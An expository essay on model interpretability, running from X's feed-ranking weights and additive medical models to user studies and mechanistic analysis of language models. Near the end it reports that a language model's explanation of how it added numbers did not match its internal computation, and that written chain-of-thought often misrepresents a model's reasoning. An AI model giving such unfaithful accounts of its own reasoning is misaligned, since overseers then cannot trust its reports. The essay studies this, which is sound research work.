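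Later releases filled some of these gaps. In May, X (2026) added a small trained version of the model that outsiders could run. On 13 August it published the working weights and much more of the surrounding code. PCWPlus' *Most már megnézheted, hogy az X algoritmusa visszafogta-e a posztjaidat*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the new code is roughly 10 to 15 times the previous size. The January release was therefore probably simple partly because of what X had left out.

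Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"), lists many of the August weights. Several can be set beside those that Brigadir and Boykis recorded:

| Predicted action | 2023 weight | August 2026 weight |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 27 | 5 |
| Copy the link | not listed | 20 |
| Mute the author | −74, combined with other negative reactions | −58.8 |
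| Report | −369 | −234 |

These weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have already done so. Readers quickly misinterpreted them too, claiming that one report cancelled out 468 likes because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. The next day, X explained in the code that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012.

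The explanation justifies a large report weight, but not the choice of −234 over −150. A few other parts of the code are better justified. For example, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walk-through of the August code, mentions a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections with the relevant law quoted above it.

Some hand-written rules survived the redesign with the same numbers. In 2023 the system reduced the scores of repeated posts by one author with the multiplier

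0.75 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.25

where *n* is the number of that author's posts already placed. The first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third 43.75%. The August 2026 code uses the same percentages. It also still multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, as in 2023.

X has also added new rules. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* that X changed its code in July 2026 to favour posts from people who follow each other, a change Hutchinson thought should not have been necessary. In the August code, the rule adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts from these accounts, raising it from 5 to 20. This raises the contribution from 0.05 to 0.2 if the model predicts a 1% chance of a reply, and from 0.5 to 2 if it predicts 10%. The rule therefore does little for friends whose posts the user enjoys but is unlikely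 to reply to. X could make this change by editing one number, whereas retraining the network to get the same result would have been slower and harder to predict.

With the August release, an outsider can trace how a set of predictions becomes a score, but can't reproduce the predictions for a real user because the code comes with artificial data. X is testing a tool called Under the Hood that reduces the secrecy somewhat by letting some users download a summary of the labels that may have limited their posts' visibility. Neither the code nor the tool shows why the network gave a post a 2% chance of a reply. More disclosure would help less with that question, because the prediction depends on a large number of fitted weights.

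### Entanglement and technical debt

Engineers at Google had described the upkeep of such systems a decade earlier, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015). The paper applied the idea of technical debt, the extra work that engineering shortcuts create later, to machine learning. One problem it described was entanglement, or "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If engineers add, remove or alter one input to a model and retrain it, the weights on all the other inputs may change.

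The search example with the plumber shows that part of this problem has nothing to do with learning. Nobody trained that formula, but raising one weight still reordered unrelated results, because every page's score depended on the same sum. Retraining adds a further effect. Suppose a fitted formula is

score = 1 × links + 2 × clicks

and pages with one more unit of links have, on average, half a unit more of clicks. If an engineer deletes clicks from a hand-set formula, the weight on links stays at 1. If a least-squares procedure refits the formula without clicks, the weight on links becomes 1 + 2 × 0.5, or 2, because links now also stand in for the missing clicks. Lipton's flu model, in which the weight on vaccination could change sign, has the same cause. Google's regressions are open to this effect as well, even though Kim called the signals hand-crafted.

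The other kinds of technical debt that Sculley and colleagues described come mostly from size and from connections between programs. One is undeclared users, other teams that rely on a model's output without telling its owners. If the owners improve the model and its typical output falls from 0.6 to 0.4, another team's filter with a cut-off of 0.5 will behave differently. Ordinary programs can have the same problem, and R1's rules had a similar one when they used facts that distant rules had left in working memory.

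Glue code, which moves data into and out of general-purpose machine-learning packages, also needs maintenance. Sculley and colleagues thought that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% glue code. This was a rough illustration, not a survey result, but Twitter's older system fits the general picture. X lists 17 shared components and nine more for the feed, including two it calls "legacy". Most are data services, search indexes, filters and frameworks for connecting everything. Replacing hand-made features with a single network can remove much of this code and the work of maintaining it, while making individual predictions harder to explain.

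Code left over from old experiments makes any large program harder to maintain. Sculley and colleagues cited the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. The August 2026 version of X's code contains several features that are switched off by default, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. One is a complete alternative method of scoring posts, and another would show new users almost no posts from unfamiliar accounts. A maintainer has to know about these switches as well as the rules currently in use.

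Designers also choose some of the connections between parts. X built its network so that each prediction about a post depends only on that post and the user's context, not on the other candidate posts. X can therefore store scored posts for three minutes and reuse them when someone refreshes the feed. The hand-written rule about repeated authors makes one post's score depend on another, because it cuts the score of an author's second post by 37.5%.

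## Three experiments on whether people understand readable models

After Twitter published its ranking code, many people could follow individual rules but still drew wrong conclusions about what the system did. Researchers have studied how much readability helps people understand a system, using a model of pneumonia risk, a formula for apartment prices and a hand-designed image feature.

### A readable model learned from patient records

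In the mid-1990s, a research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project nevertheless rejected the networks.

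Another program in the project learned IF-THEN rules from the records, including the rule in Lipton's pneumonia example that asthma lowers a patient's risk. The records showed this because hospitals had usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A program that used the rule to decide whom to admit could have sent them home instead.

The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it. They worried more about what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received extra care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and nobody would have known to correct it. The project used logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but in a single weight that was easy to change.

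Caruana and colleagues returned to one set of these records, covering 14,199 patients and 46 features, with a generalised additive model. This kind of model has a separate curve for each feature and adds up the values it reads from the curves:

score = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

risk of death = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−score))

Here *b* is a baseline and each *f* is a curve. The model also had ten terms that each depended on two features, and Caruana and colleagues drew these terms as coloured maps. A training procedure fitted all 56 terms to the records of 9,847 patients. On the other 4,352 patients, the model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees and are hard to read. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same records, so the readable model lost little accuracy,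 if any.

### Reading and editing a curve

The model's curve for age is level up to 50, rises slowly until 66, then climbs quickly and levels off in very old age. With a baseline risk of 10% and every other term at zero, it gives these predictions:

| Age | Value on the age curve | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | −0.27 | 7.8% |
| 70 | 0 | 10.0% |
| 82 | +0.20 | 12.0% |
| 86 | +0.35 | 13.6% |

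Age also appears in some of the two-feature terms, including one with cancer, so this curve isn't its whole effect. But a doctor can see the curve's details and question them. For example, the curve jumps slightly at 67, which Caruana and colleagues think might reflect changes in activity or health insurance after retirement. It also dips after 100, probably because the records contained very few patients that old.

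The curve for asthma has only two points, with and without the condition. Suppose it lowers the score of patients with asthma by 0.3 (an invented figure), and an 86-year-old with asthma has a predicted risk of 10.5%. Deleting the curve raises the risk to 13.6%, and redrawing it so that asthma adds 0.3 to the score raises the risk to 17.6%. Each edit changes the score by the same amount for every patient with asthma, as long as asthma doesn't also appear in a two-feature term. The effect of an edit is therefore much easier to predict than in XCON.

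The prediction holds only if nobody retrains the model, because retraining may shift part of asthma's effect onto related features such as chronic lung disease. The records also include few patients with asthma who went without aggressive care, so they can't show how high the asthma curve should be. A doctor has to supply that value and justify it.

Reading the curves also turned up problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower risk, possibly because those patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve revealed a failure of label grounding. It had a strange shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero, which meant either that their heart rate was normal or that nobody had measured it. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120.

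Caruana and colleagues' additive model was learned from data, like the thyroid rules that Induct produced, and hand-engineering part of it made it less accurate. Medical experts in the earlier project had divided age and other measurements into ranges, with ten for age. When the model used these ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

They also built a much larger model, with 4,456 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Nobody could easily look through the curves for that many terms, so they ranked the terms by how much each had raised one patient's score. For a patient with a 93% predicted risk, the top four terms were all counts of hospital stays. The ranking makes single predictions easy to trace, but a false pattern the model had learned could go unnoticed among the thousands of other terms.

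### Later doubts about the curves

Two readable models can fit the same data almost equally well and suggest different causes. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) demonstrated this with artificial data in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*. They made the outcome depend directly on three features, one of which was close to the square of a fourth. A model with the correct three features had a typical error of 0.528. Replacing one of the three with the fourth feature gave an error of 0.539, and the errors varied by about 0.01 from run to run. Someone who read only the second model would have concluded that the wrong feature mattered. Zhang and colleagues advise caution in calling additive models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses.

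An experiment can sometimes settle what a curve means. *SeqMaestro* (2026) describes additive models of genetic sequences, each shown in full by ten curves. If a curve jumps at some value, biologists can design sequences on either side of the jump and test whether it is real. Doctors usually can't run such experiments because, for example, withholding intensive care from patients with asthma to check a curve would be unethical.

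Other recent work tries to make additive models easier to read. *BAM* (2026) restricts the two-feature terms to simple formulas. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and Rosenberger, 2024) used the number of peaks and dips in a curve to predict how much mental effort people felt it required, in a study with 57 participants and 144 plots. But the study measured perceived effort, and a reader can find a curve easy and still misinterpret it.

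### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Caruana and colleagues already knew about asthma before they drew their curves, and they didn't test whether doctors could understand them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018, final version 2021), tested readers in four experiments with 3,800 people.

Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with help from a model. Some had a model with two features and others had one with eight. Some saw the formula, while others saw a "black box" that showed only the inputs and the predicted price. The predictions were the same for nearly every apartment, so differences in people's answers came from how the researchers had presented the model. The two-feature formula was

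price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-feature formula, which Lipton would call simulatable, were clearly the best at guessing its predictions.

But people with the two-feature formula followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs. Both groups would have done better to follow the model more closely, because it was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments. People with the two-feature formula reported more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference didn't affect their estimates and was not significant in the second experiment.

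The most surprising result concerned an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives

$1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

The model prices an apartment of the same size with one bathroom at $816,000, so it adds $700,000 for two extra bathrooms that a one-bedroom apartment hardly needs. People who could see the formula had enough information to notice this, yet their own estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people given a black box.

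The other experiments looked for the reason:

| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Effect of seeing the formula on the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | People corrected the model less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | People corrected the model less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before meeting the model | No significant difference |
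| 4 | 800 | Half the people received a warning about the unusual layout | People corrected the model less without the warning, with no significant difference when they had it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd layout. The results of the last two experiments fit this explanation, because both the warning and an earlier look at the apartment would have helped people notice the layout. In the first two experiments, people may also have anchored on their own guess of what the model would predict. Those with the formula correctly guessed the model's prediction, which was too high, so their anchor was too high as well. Those with a black box apparently assumed the model would allow for the layout and guessed too low, which may have helped them correct its mistake.

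Too much detail may also have hurt people's judgments about ordinary apartments. In the first two experiments, people who saw the full eight-feature formula did worst at guessing the model's predictions, following them and estimating prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this only after the experiments, so it is weaker evidence than the results of the tests they had planned.

The participants were members of the public working on a single task, and specialists might do better. The formula did help the researchers find a weakness in the model. They could see from the bathroom coefficient that the model would misprice an apartment with too many bathrooms, and they designed the test around that. But the formula could distract someone who was just trying to estimate a price.

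### What later user studies found

An explanation's size doesn't affect every test the same way. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features affected people's ability to tell which of two models was more accurate, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had found that people were better at predicting a model's output when it had fewer features. The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of 100 people in which larger explanations slowed responses and reduced satisfaction. In another study it describes, more than 1,500 people were more likely to accept an AI system's decisions, even wrong ones, when the decisions came with explanations.

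The closest recent follow-up to the apartment experiments used an additive model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. Half of them saw the model's curves. Among people who had to choose whether to rely on the model, 63.9% of those who saw the curves did so, compared with 60.2% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Letting people adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles raised the share who relied on it from 51.1% to 73.9%.

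People who saw the curves also made slightly smaller errors, about 109 bicycles on average instead of 116. This difference wasn't statistically significant either, but Bohlen and colleagues calculated that they would have needed well over 1,000 people to detect such a small effect reliably. The researchers showed the curves only once, before people made their choice, and didn't check whether anyone studied them. The results support the earlier finding that people don't necessarily trust a readable model more, but the researchers didn't test whether the curves help people catch a particular mistake.

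People's own reports of understanding are a poor substitute for such tests. In *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), the participants who had received no explanation of the forecasting model reported understanding it best.

### Turning a hand-designed feature back into pictures

A feature can be harder to understand than the apartment formula even when engineers know exactly how a program computes it. Around 2013, the most popular feature for detecting objects in photographs was the histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG. To compute HOG, a program divides an image into small cells and adds up how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within each cell. It then rescales the totals to reduce the effect of lighting.

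In a simplified version with three directions, a brightly lit cell might have totals of 200, 0 and 100, and a similar cell in a dark corner might have totals of 2, 0 and 1. Dividing each total by the cell's sum gives 0.67, 0 and 0.33 for both. A detector then combines the numbers from many cells using weights learned from labelled photographs, so it is a feature-engineered pipeline.

Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues wrote in *HOGgles* (2013) that researchers often couldn't explain such a detector's mistakes. One detector classified a patch of sea water as a car with high confidence. Some researchers blamed the features for such errors, while others blamed the training images or the learning algorithm. To find the cause, Vondrick and colleagues converted the HOG numbers back into pictures.

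Many images produce nearly the same HOG numbers, so there is no exact way to reverse the calculation. Their best method used about 1,000 pairs of fragments learned from about a million examples. Each pair consisted of a small piece of a picture and the HOG numbers that go with it. The method then had two steps:

1. Express the HOG numbers *y* as a weighted sum of a few HOG fragments, *y* ≈ *V*α, where *V* holds the fragments and α the weights.
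2. Apply the same weights to the matching picture fragments, *x* = *U*α, to get the picture *x*.

The picture made from the sea water looked like a car. Other detectors had mistaken buses for chairs and cherries for people. These errors seemed absurd in the photographs but reasonable in the HOG pictures. Vondrick and colleagues concluded that "the features are to blame", and that more data or a better learning algorithm would probably not remove the errors.

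Another HOG picture, made from a photograph of a man in a dark room, clearly showed the wall, a lamp post and a chair behind him, which were almost invisible in the photograph. HOG is designed to ignore differences in lighting, which is sensible because an object should look much the same to a detector by day and at dusk. But this also amplifies faint edges in the background, which adds clutter that people can't see to the detector's input.

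Vondrick and colleagues tested the pictures by asking people which of 20 kinds of object each one showed. People were right 38% of the time with the pictures and 19% with the standard HOG diagrams, which draw the edge directions as short strokes. Guessing would give 5%. Even doctoral students in computer vision at MIT, who knew how to compute HOG, got only 23% right with the diagrams. However, people recognised bicycles more often from the diagrams than from the pictures.

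The pictures can also mislead, because the fragments were learned from ordinary photographs and can add details that HOG doesn't record. For example, HOG contains no explicit colour information, but a colour version of the method often gave grass and sky the right colours. A convincing car in a picture may therefore come partly from the photographs behind the fragments.

*Visualizing Object Detection Features* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2015), a longer version of the study, reports an experiment in which people acted as the detector. They judged HOG pictures of about 5,000 image patches for each kind of object, with 25 people per patch. They matched the real detector on cars, and were slightly better at detecting chairs and slightly worse at detecting people. When they saw the original photographs of the chair patches, they were almost perfect. Vondrick and colleagues took this as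 evidence that HOG discards too much detail. Some detail may also have been lost in making the pictures, since a slower method, which took days, recovered more of it.

They also inverted the learned features of AlexNet, an early deep neural network for recognising images. The resulting images were blurry but preserved some shapes and colours. Their work shows that a hand-designed feature can need the same kind of investigation as a learned one, and that a tool learned from data can help. Because of their budget, they studied detection errors only for HOG, so their work doesn't show whether mistakes made with learned features are harder to explain.

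### Small models and large networks

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could measure how well people understood their model because every question had a correct answer. Anyone can calculate what the two-feature formula will predict, and reading it was enough to find an apartment it would price badly. Researchers could run the same tests on an additive model with ten curves. They could also ask people which patients' predictions would change after an edit to the model, and by how much, but none of the experiments described here did so.

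It's much harder to write such questions for a network with millions of weights. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) describes an indirect test in which people choose the most accurate of three image classifiers. All three make the same decisions on five images, so people can judge them only by their explanations. But the researchers selected images for which the more accurate classifiers produced more reasonable explanations. Someone could therefore choose correctly by picking the classifier whose explanations looked most sensible, without being able to predict how any of the three would behave on a new image.

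## Language models: how much of a learned system can be recovered

The networks behind chatbots are the clearest example of systems whose behaviour nobody wrote. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that developers design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge. Training adjusts billions of weights, and nobody can easily decipher the result.

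Anyone who has a language model's weights can repeat every multiplication that led to an answer, as Creel noted about a much smaller network. But the record would consist of billions of numbers, with nothing to show how they relate to the subject of the text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to use a network's weights and internal activity to recover a computation that people can follow.

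### Neurons without names

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produces one new token at a time. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes its main parts. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer adds to that list. Attention layers copy information from one token's list to another's. Between them, layers of neurons combine the numbers already in a list and add new ones.

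R1's contexts had names, even if McDermott called them bare symbols. A neuron in a language model has only a position, such as number 2760 in layer 28. Researchers can collect the texts that make it most active and guess a name from them, but many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. In a well-known example from an image network, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

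The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern spread over several neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three topics. Football could have the pattern (1, 0), chemistry (−0.5, 0.87) and law (−0.5, −0.87). When several topics come up together, their patterns add. To measure how strongly a topic is present, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activity by the topic's number for that neuron and adds the results:

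| Topics in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Football score | Chemistry score | Law score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Chemistry | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Law | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Football and chemistry | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores identify a single topic correctly and two topics at half strength, but when all three occur together, the patterns cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only if few of the concepts occur together, which is usually true of text. It also makes the neurons hard to label. Neuron 1's activity is −0.5 for both chemistry and law, so a person who looks at that neuron alone can't tell them apart.

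### Extracting features and tracing their influence

If superposition is the problem, one remedy is to find the patterns and study those instead of the neurons. Interpretability researchers call such a pattern a feature, although nobody designed it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this approach at Anthropic on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Slightly simplified, their method has five steps:

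1. Train a second network to reproduce what the model's neuron layers add at each token, using 30 million features. The output is approximately *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …, where *a* is how active a feature is and *d* is the pattern it contributes. Training keeps almost all the *a*'s at zero, so only a few features explain each token.
2. Read the passages that make a feature active and give it a name, such as "Texas".
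3. For one particular prompt, calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The resulting map is called an attribution graph.
4. Remove the minor connections, and group features with related meanings by hand.
5. Suppress or swap some of the features inside the original model, and check that its output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step matters because the graph describes the substitute network, which only approximates the model. Lindsey and colleagues add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and nobody can interpret those terms.

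A simple example is the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". There was also a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than the AlphaZero probes provided, because it shows that the model used the information it contained.

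Lindsey and colleagues also tried to predict the effects of edits in a less tidy setting, rhyming couplets written by Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for a possible final word, such as "rabbit", were often active before the model began the second line. The team inserted features for either "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 poems. The model ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases, often rewording the whole line to reach it. An engineer editing one of XCON's rules would want a more reliable result, but the team could still predict the effect of most of these edits to a learned system.

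### How the model added 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku could add two-digit numbers in its head, so to speak, without writing down any steps. For 36 + 59, the attribution graph showed two paths running in parallel:

| Path | Feature for the second number | Feature that combines the numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | Add something near 57 | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
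| Last digit | Add something ending in 9 | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The model then combined the two results to get 95. Neither path is enough alone, but together they can be, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. If the model simply picked the closest such number, its rough estimate could be off by almost 5 without causing a mistake. An estimate of 89, for example, would lead to 85.

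When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer prompt and found the same features as before, and none that corresponded to carrying. They think the explanation doesn't match the computation because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through whatever adjustments to the weights made its answers more accurate.

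The schoolbook explanation justifies the answer well, because it shows why 95 is correct, but it is a false trace of how the model reached it. Compton and Jansen similarly said that medical experts justify a decision without reporting how they reached it.

The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in unexpected places. One was a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when a period of about 39 minutes would end if it started at minute 6. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the year of publication, the model in effect added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The label "6 plus 9" therefore accurately described the feature's role in quite different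 texts. How the model detected that these texts called for addition is still unexplained.

Other researchers have described addition differently. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* also reports one process that estimates the size of the answer and another that computes remainders, such as whether the answer is odd or even. But it attributes the remainders mainly to the attention layers, which Anthropic's method holds fixed and doesn't explain. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represented numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and proposed that the models add by moving around it. This is like moving forward 9 hours from 6 on a ten-hour clock, which leads to 5.

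These accounts could all be correct, since they concern different models. They could also be different descriptions of much the same computation. Stockfish's maintainers could check any description of its old formula by reading the code.

### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those explain only a small fraction of what the model did. For instance, they found planned rhymes in only about half the poems they studied, and couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned the other rhymes or their features had missed the planning.

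Attention is one of the largest gaps. The graphs treat the movement of information between tokens as given, so they can't show why the model attended to one word and not another. In an example about opposites, the crucial step from "small" to "large" seemed to work by changing what the model attended to, which the method could not show. Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features changed the answer as expected, but only when the researchers made the new features about six times as active as normal.

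Someone might also give plausible names to meaningless patterns. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons it made. Méloux and colleagues collect reports that several interpretability methods, including probes and feature extraction, have produced convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. They want researchers to treat each explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against specific alternatives.

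Tests that change a model's answer in a specific way offer some protection against false findings, because editing a meaningless set of features would be unlikely to turn "Austin" into "Sacramento". But Méloux and colleagues warn that even causal methods have produced such findings. A successful edit also doesn't show that the graph is complete.

### Networks with few connections

Researchers can train a network to have simpler connections from the start, instead of trying to untangle it after training. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections.

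They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do it. They deleted parts of the network by freezing them at their average activity. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting text.

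The circuit for quotation marks had only 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detected quotation marks, and another distinguished double marks from single ones. An attention head then used the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The researchers took about a day to work out each circuit they studied by hand, and they picked ones that looked simple.

A circuit for closing lists gave the team a chance to predict mistakes. In Python, a simple list ends with one square bracket and a list inside another list ends with two. The model estimated the depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and chose two closing brackets if the average was high enough. With an invented cut-off of 0.15, this gives:

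| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets the model adds | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | Yes |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | Yes |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.1 | 1 | No |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | No |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit and then produced them in the model. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had similarly used their apartment formula to find an apartment it would price badly. For the narrow task they studied, Gao and colleagues understood a trained network well enough to predict where it would fail, which the builders of hand-written systems often could not do.

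Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a network of a given size, removing more connections made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the network larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same improved both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect such networks ever to match the best models. They also expect that explaining complex behaviour would take enormous circuits even if the method worked well at that scale. A readable network could therefore become as hard to survey as a rule base with thousands of rules.

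Researchers have tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one, so that they can study the sparse model and apply what they learn to the ordinary one. In an early test, changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark made the ordinary model much more likely to output the other type.

### When a readable circuit is wrong

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication of the OpenAI study, found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits that looked readable. It also found that the search for a circuit could produce a spurious one. One test looked for a circuit that produced the word "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, which the model had no reason to do. The search found one with about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about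 ten parts.

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The search for circuits used only sentences about a man and a woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching Leo's gender or by choosing the opposite of Mia's. The full model also ranked the right pronoun first on most sentences about two men or two women, with an average probability of 81%, so it can't have relied on the second method. But many of the circuits gave the right pronoun almost no chance on those sentences, so a person who read one of them would have understood a simple mechanism that the model did not use.

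The replication deleted parts by setting them to zero, which made the circuits smaller than OpenAI's method would have. Its author suspects that freezing parts at their average might have been more faithful but would have required about 100 parts for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. The results cast doubt on the search for circuits, but not on sparse training itself. They also make the bracket example more convincing, because Gao and colleagues confirmed that prediction in the whole model, not just in the circuit.

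### Whether neurons were readable all along

In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on interpreting neurons too early. Nick Cammarata, who helped publish some of the best-known evidence for superposition, now thinks he and others misread it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he blames the misreading on design flaws in an early image network and weak tools for studying it. With ordinary improvements to the design and the same training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the network's last layer became easy to interpret.

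Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in another model. Some of the difference comes from what counts as one job. In Cammarata's account, neurons gain related meanings during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the texts that activated the neuron after training might have called these meanings unrelated. He describes the essay as informal and its conclusion as a working hypothesis.

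Two more systematic studies support part of the argument. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Using only a description, another model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from a random one with 95% accuracy. The team, which included Cammarata, concedes that some neurons do have several meanings. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's output. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of one model adds "John" both when the text is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is about the Gospel writer John. But in the cases they sampled, a neuron did two unrelated things at the same moment only about 1% of the time or less.

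If these results hold up, label grounding in language models is much better than most researchers believed, but they would not make the whole model easy to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed at each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. Similarly, XCON's maintainers could read every rule but had difficulty working out how thousands of them acted together.

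### Written reasoning and an expert system's trace

Language models can also write out their reasoning in ordinary English before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. Unlike MYCIN's answers to WHY, this text can include medical reasons. For example, a language model can explain when a doctor should prescribe tetracycline to a child anyway.

MYCIN's trace was accurate but often lacked reasons. A language model's written reasoning gives plenty of reasons, but they may not be the ones that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues say that written reasoning often misrepresents what happens inside the model, and they doubt that doctors should rely on it for diagnosis.

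The model described carrying the 1 only after it had answered 95, so that description could not have influenced the answer. Reasoning written before an answer can influence it, because the model reads its own earlier text as it continues. On a long problem, the model may need to write down intermediate results, much as a person needs paper for long division. Developers therefore find written reasoning useful for checking what a model is doing, even though it is an incomplete record.

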